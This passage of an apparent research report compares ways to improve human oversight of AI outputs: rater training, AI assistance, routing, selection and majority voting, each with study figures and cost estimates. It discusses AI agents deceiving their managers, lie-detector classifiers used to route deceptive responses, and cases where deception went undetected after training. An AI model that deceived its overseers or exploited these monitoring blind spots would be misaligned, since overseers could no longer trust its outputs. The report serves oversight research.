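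To counter satisfaction of search, the form could show the question "Is anything else wrong?" after each flag, and some practice outputs could contain both a taught error and an untaught one. Both are only suggestions, because research on scans and baggage may not apply to reading text.

Nobody seems to have tested how often old cases need to be replaced, though replacing them regularly is an obvious precaution. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2019), a newsletter from a Swiss security research organisation, recommends regularly updating screeners' image libraries based on systematic threat assessments. In medical education, institutions commonly require examiners to take refresher training, but none of the studies reviewed in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* covered it.

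Trainers can decide when to replace lessons by comparing the break-even share with the taught types' share of the errors they sample from each new model. In the example, the break-even share could be as high as 36%, so a cautious team would start replacing lessons when the taught types fell to about that level, rather than waiting for 25%.

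## Training compared with AI assistance, selection and pooling

Instead of training people, an organisation that wants to catch more errors could give its raters help from an AI, hire people who are already good at the work, have several people judge each output, or save its best reviewers for the outputs most likely to be wrong. Researchers have tested several of these options directly on people who judge AI outputs, but no such test of adaptive training is known.

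### Help from an AI

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. Many of the items resemble oversight work, such as deciding whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe task or whether an AI trading agent had deceived its manager. Three raters judged each item without AI help, three with one kind of AI help, and three with another kind. They took the most common answer in each group of three as that committee's verdict.

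One kind of help showed raters up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Committee accuracy | No help | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
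| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely moved because the committees also became more accurate on items that the model got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's. This trade-off is bad for oversight, since a rater who repeats a model's correct answer adds nothing to it. On detailed plans for unsafe robot tasks, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

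Offering raters alternative answers did not protect them from the AI's mistakes. In a dataset about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, even though they could not see which answer was Sonnet's top one. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about culture it filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself.

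The comparison is observational. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random. A weaker group of raters would probably have done worse whether the model was right or wrong, but the assisted groups did better where it was right. The assistants couldn't search the web, which may help explain why candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on a set of web-search questions.

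The way AI help is shown to raters seems to matter. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had raters check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. It compared nine ways of showing them the work of an AI fact-checker, built by the researchers, on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. Only one significantly raised raters' overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. It showed the AI's search results and selected quotations but hid its reasoning and verdict. Raters improved from 71.3% to 79.3% where the hidden verdict was right and did no worse where it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). When raters also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did even better where the AI was right but significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong.

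Evidence no longer helped when Jain and colleagues later tested the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. The raters' unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The rise in unaided accuracy is encouraging for training, although weaker raters may have stopped taking part. These results also suggest that an organisation should test its AI help again after a course. Some of the tutoring studies also found that help can leave people less able to work without it.

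Paying for accuracy was less useful. A bonus that doubled the hourly rate for raters who got at least 80% right did not significantly change accuracy on the difficult sentences (68.9% against 67.3%).

In an older OpenAI project, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model to criticise code and compared its help with a second human opinion. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and were asked to check that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were harder for people to find than natural ones that a rater had already caught. Trainers could use the same check to avoid planting errors that are too easy to find.

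Contractors working alone took a median of 50 minutes per review and still caught far fewer inserted bugs than the critic did. When they started from the critic's comments, they wrote more complete reviews than they did alone and reported fewer imaginary problems than the critic did. The researchers also ran the critic on answers that one rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person who checked the answer using the critique found a serious fault 24% of the time. When a second rater reviewed answers that the first had called flawless, without a critique, they rated them as badly only 6% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Both the critic and the programs were simple by today's standards.

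### Deciding which outputs need a person

If AI help makes people repeat the AI's mistakes, an organisation could collect separate verdicts from people and the AI and choose between them. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items and unaided committees on 62.5%. The committee alone was right on 12.7% of all items, and Sonnet alone on 15.5%. A rule that always picked whichever source was right, called a perfect router, would therefore score 78.0% (65.3% + 12.7%).

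Real routers captured almost none of this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and kind of help. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

A router has to detect when the model is wrong, but the usual signs of uncertainty were often missing. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times while the human committee was right. A router that accepts consistent answers would keep Sonnet's wrong answer on all 39. Across three datasets about safety and deception, three routing methods all missed the same 59% of the corrections that people could have supplied. On the other five datasets, the share missed by all three was only 3% or 4%. Methods that accepted more human corrections also replaced more of the model's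 correct answers with wrong human ones. Better calibration of the model's confidence did not solve this.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) had found even less to gain with an earlier model, GPT-5-mini. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, and routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. On deception tasks, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Splitting those tasks into smaller questions didn't help either. The model's questions were about the content of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and never about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

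Jain and colleagues sent people only the 280 sentences where their fact-checker was least confident. On those sentences, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and a vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. This routing raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% with unaided raters, and to 91.3% when the raters also saw the evidence. Some of the raters who saw the evidence had practised in earlier rounds, and practised raters later reached 90.3% without help, so practice may explain part of the second gain. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which slightly inflates the results.

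A developer can look for signs of deception inside a model instead of asking it how sure it is. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this by the research organisation FAR.AI. A simple classifier reads the model's internal activity and scores how likely each response is to be deceptive. Responses above a cut-off go to an expensive, trusted reviewer, and the rest go to a cheap one who is easier to fool. The developer then trains the model on both reviewers' verdicts. When the classifier was set to flag 99% of deceptive responses, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for the smallest Llama model and 14% for the largest.

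The saving depends on the detector's training data. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 responses are deceptive and the detector flags 90% of the deceptive ones. For one Qwen model, a detector trained on similar data flagged 1.9% of honest responses, so the trusted reviewers would read about 10,700 responses, 84% of them deceptive. Detectors trained on a different dataset flagged 43% to 67% of honest responses, so the reviewers would read about 48,000 to 69,000. The test was somewhat artificial, because anyone who read the whole conversation could identify the lie. The test did not measure how well trusted human reviewers judge the flagged responses, and they would still need the skills that training is meant to provide.

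### Choosing better people

At police and border agencies, facial recognition software proposes a match and a person checks it. These agencies have long had to choose between training reviewers and selecting them. In *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 people took a standard test of face recognition. Their ability varied widely, and the highest scorers agreed most with algorithms about which faces look alike. The study does not show how many false matches each reviewer would catch. In CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), Dobolyi argues that a reviewer's ability needs measuring just as an AI model's does.

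Selection can work well in facial recognition. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven people chosen for exceptional ability scored 97% on a difficult matching test, compared with 82% for students and 90% for trained forensic examiners, though the difference between the selected people and the examiners was not statistically significant. *Selecting police super-recognisers* also found selected people about as accurate as existing professionals. The study used three online tests to choose candidates and then retested them in the laboratory, a sensible precaution because some people do well on a first test by luck.

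The case for training is weaker in face matching. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed eleven courses for police, passport and border staff and noted that nobody had established whether such courses improve accuracy. Other attempts to teach face matching have had limited success. *Solving the Border Control Problem* discusses an experiment in which trained examiners beat students on all three tests but beat untrained colleagues from their own organisation on only one. Motivation or the organisation's hiring may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of training.

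Selecting people is likely to work better than training them when ability varies widely, stays stable and is hard to teach, and when the organisation has more applicants than it needs. Face matching fits this description, but checking citations probably doesn't, because most people can do it once they think of it. Most of the scientists in Martin-Boyle's study noticed fabricated citation details only once they had a checklist, so a selection test would have rejected people who just needed a reminder. Nobody knows how much of the variation among AI overseers is stable and hard to teach, and how much comes from people not thinking to check.

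### Adding more raters

If three raters make independent mistakes and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

When each rater's accuracy, p, is 80%, the majority of three raters is right 90% of the time. The gain is smaller if some outputs mislead all three. In the table, each rater's accuracy stays at 80% while the share of outputs that all three get wrong varies.

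| Outputs that fool everybody | Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 90% |
| 10% | 80% | 87% |
| 15% | 80% | 84% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, the raters share every mistake, and adding a hundred more people like them would change nothing.

Real votes range from very useful to useless. These are results for Shi and colleagues' unaided raters:

| Task | One rater | Vote of three |
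|---|---|---|
| Questions about culture | 60.2% | 71.0% |
| Questions that need a web search | 71.2% | 80.4% |
| Whether a robot should refuse a task | 82.9% | 84.7% |
| Whether an AI was deceptive | 45.8% | 46.9% |

Three raters making independent mistakes would have reached 92% on the robot tasks, so most of the actual raters' mistakes were shared. The first two tasks allow many different wrong answers, so raters who are wrong seldom agree, but most flagging decisions are yes-or-no questions, where everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. When raters are right less than half the time, as on the deception task, voting can't be expected to improve accuracy. Studies of whether pooling helps people spot AI-generated faces have also had mixed results, according to *Training human super recognizers detection and discrimination of AI generated faces*.

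A majority vote can lower the catch rate. If three people with the EduPanel experts' rates (44% of errors caught, 10% false alarms) made independent mistakes, their majority would catch 41% of errors, with 3% false alarms. If one person's flag were enough to mark an output as wrong, they would catch 82%, with 27% false alarms. Discrimination would be better than one person's under both rules (d′ is about 1.7 for the majority and 1.5 for a single flag, against 1.1 for one person). A monitor's employer would usually want the single-flag rule, because missing an error does more harm than checking an output again.

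The gains from practice and pooling may overlap. In Jain and colleagues' study, pooling ratings by vote raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% for new raters, but only from 82.7% to 85.8% for practised raters. The practised group had fewer votes per sentence, which may explain some of the difference.

### A course or a second rater?

Suppose 50 raters judge 100,000 outputs between them over six months, and their employer can either train each of them for four hours or have a second rater judge every output. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

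- One output in ten is faulty. Each rater catches 60% of the faulty ones and flags 10% of the sound ones.
- Raters judge 25 outputs an hour, roughly the pace of Jain and colleagues' unaided raters, and earn $15 an hour, as Shi and colleagues' did.
- An expert on $60 an hour spends three minutes on every flagged output. With two raters, one flag is enough.
- The course costs $3,000 in raters' time and another $3,000 for an expert to prepare 200 cases at 15 minutes each. Its benefit lasts for all 100,000 outputs, and false alarms stay the same.

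A second rater costs $60,000 in pay and also raises 8,100 more false alarms for the expert to check.

| | Extra errors caught | Extra cost | Cost per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second rater, independent mistakes | 2,400 | $91,500 | $38 |
| Second rater, if nobody ever notices 30% of errors | 860 | $86,900 | $101 |
| Course that raises the catch rate by 2 points | 200 | $6,600 | $33 |
| Course that raises the catch rate by 10 points | 1,000 | $9,000 | $9 |

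The course costs less per extra error caught than the second rater once it raises the catch rate by 1.7 percentage points, or by 0.6 points if 30% of errors are ones nobody ever notices. To catch as many errors as the second rater, it would have to raise the rate by 24 points, or by 9 with that shared blind spot. An employer for whom a single missed error is a disaster may want the second rater even if it costs more per extra error caught.

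The volume of work matters more than any other assumption. If the same 50 people judge only 10,000 outputs, the course costs the same but there are a tenth as many errors to catch, so the break-even gain rises from 1.7 points to 17. The break-even gain also rises if raters leave soon after the course or a new model makes its lessons obsolete. The gain must be an average over all errors, including types the course did not teach. Each extra point of false alarms adds $2,700 to the expert's bill.

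A gain of 1.7 points would be too small to confirm, because a trial with 54 people per group, like the one described for overfitting, would measure the effect only to within about seven points either way. An employer with a large volume of work might reasonably pay for a course without proof that it meets the break-even figure, but should first have evidence that it does no harm.

Selection could be cheaper than both. If 100 applicants each judge 40 outputs, half of them faulty, the test costs about $3,000 including the cases. Suppose applicants' true catch rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points. Hiring the higher-scoring half would raise the average by about 10 points. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the gain would be under 2 points, because the ranking would mostly reflect luck. In practice, the employer should rank applicants by d′ rather than by catch rate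 alone.

AI-selected evidence also adds to costs because it slows people down. In Jain and colleagues' experiments with assistance, raters judged about 14 sentences an hour, although some of the slowdown came from harder sentences. At that pace, using evidence on the 15,000 outputs where an AI is least confident would cost about $7,000 in extra pay, close to the price of the course.

### Which combinations researchers have tried

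Several of these methods have been tested together. Jain and colleagues combined routing, evidence and voting, and found that the combination worked with less practised raters. Shi and colleagues combined routing with help that shows the model's answers. The help still did harm when Sonnet was wrong, and in those cases the combined system was 7.2 points less accurate with assisted raters than with unaided ones. McAleese and colleagues tested contractors working with an AI critic. The project on AI-generated faces trained people already selected for their ability.

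No known study has combined adaptive training with any of these methods. For example, none has tested whether a course helps raters reject a wrong answer that an AI has just recommended, or whether trained reviewers do better on the outputs that a lie detector sends them.

Training pooled raters to catch different kinds of error also seems worth a trial. Suppose half of all errors are arithmetic slips and half are bad citations, and two raters each catch 80% of the slips but 40% of the bad citations. If an error counts as caught when either rater flags it, and their misses are independent within each error type, together they catch 80% of all errors. If one of them had the opposite strengths, the pair would catch 88%, although each person's catch rate would still be 60%. An organisation that already tests its raters by error type has the records it needs to form such pairs, and it could teach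 the two members different checks instead of giving both the same course.
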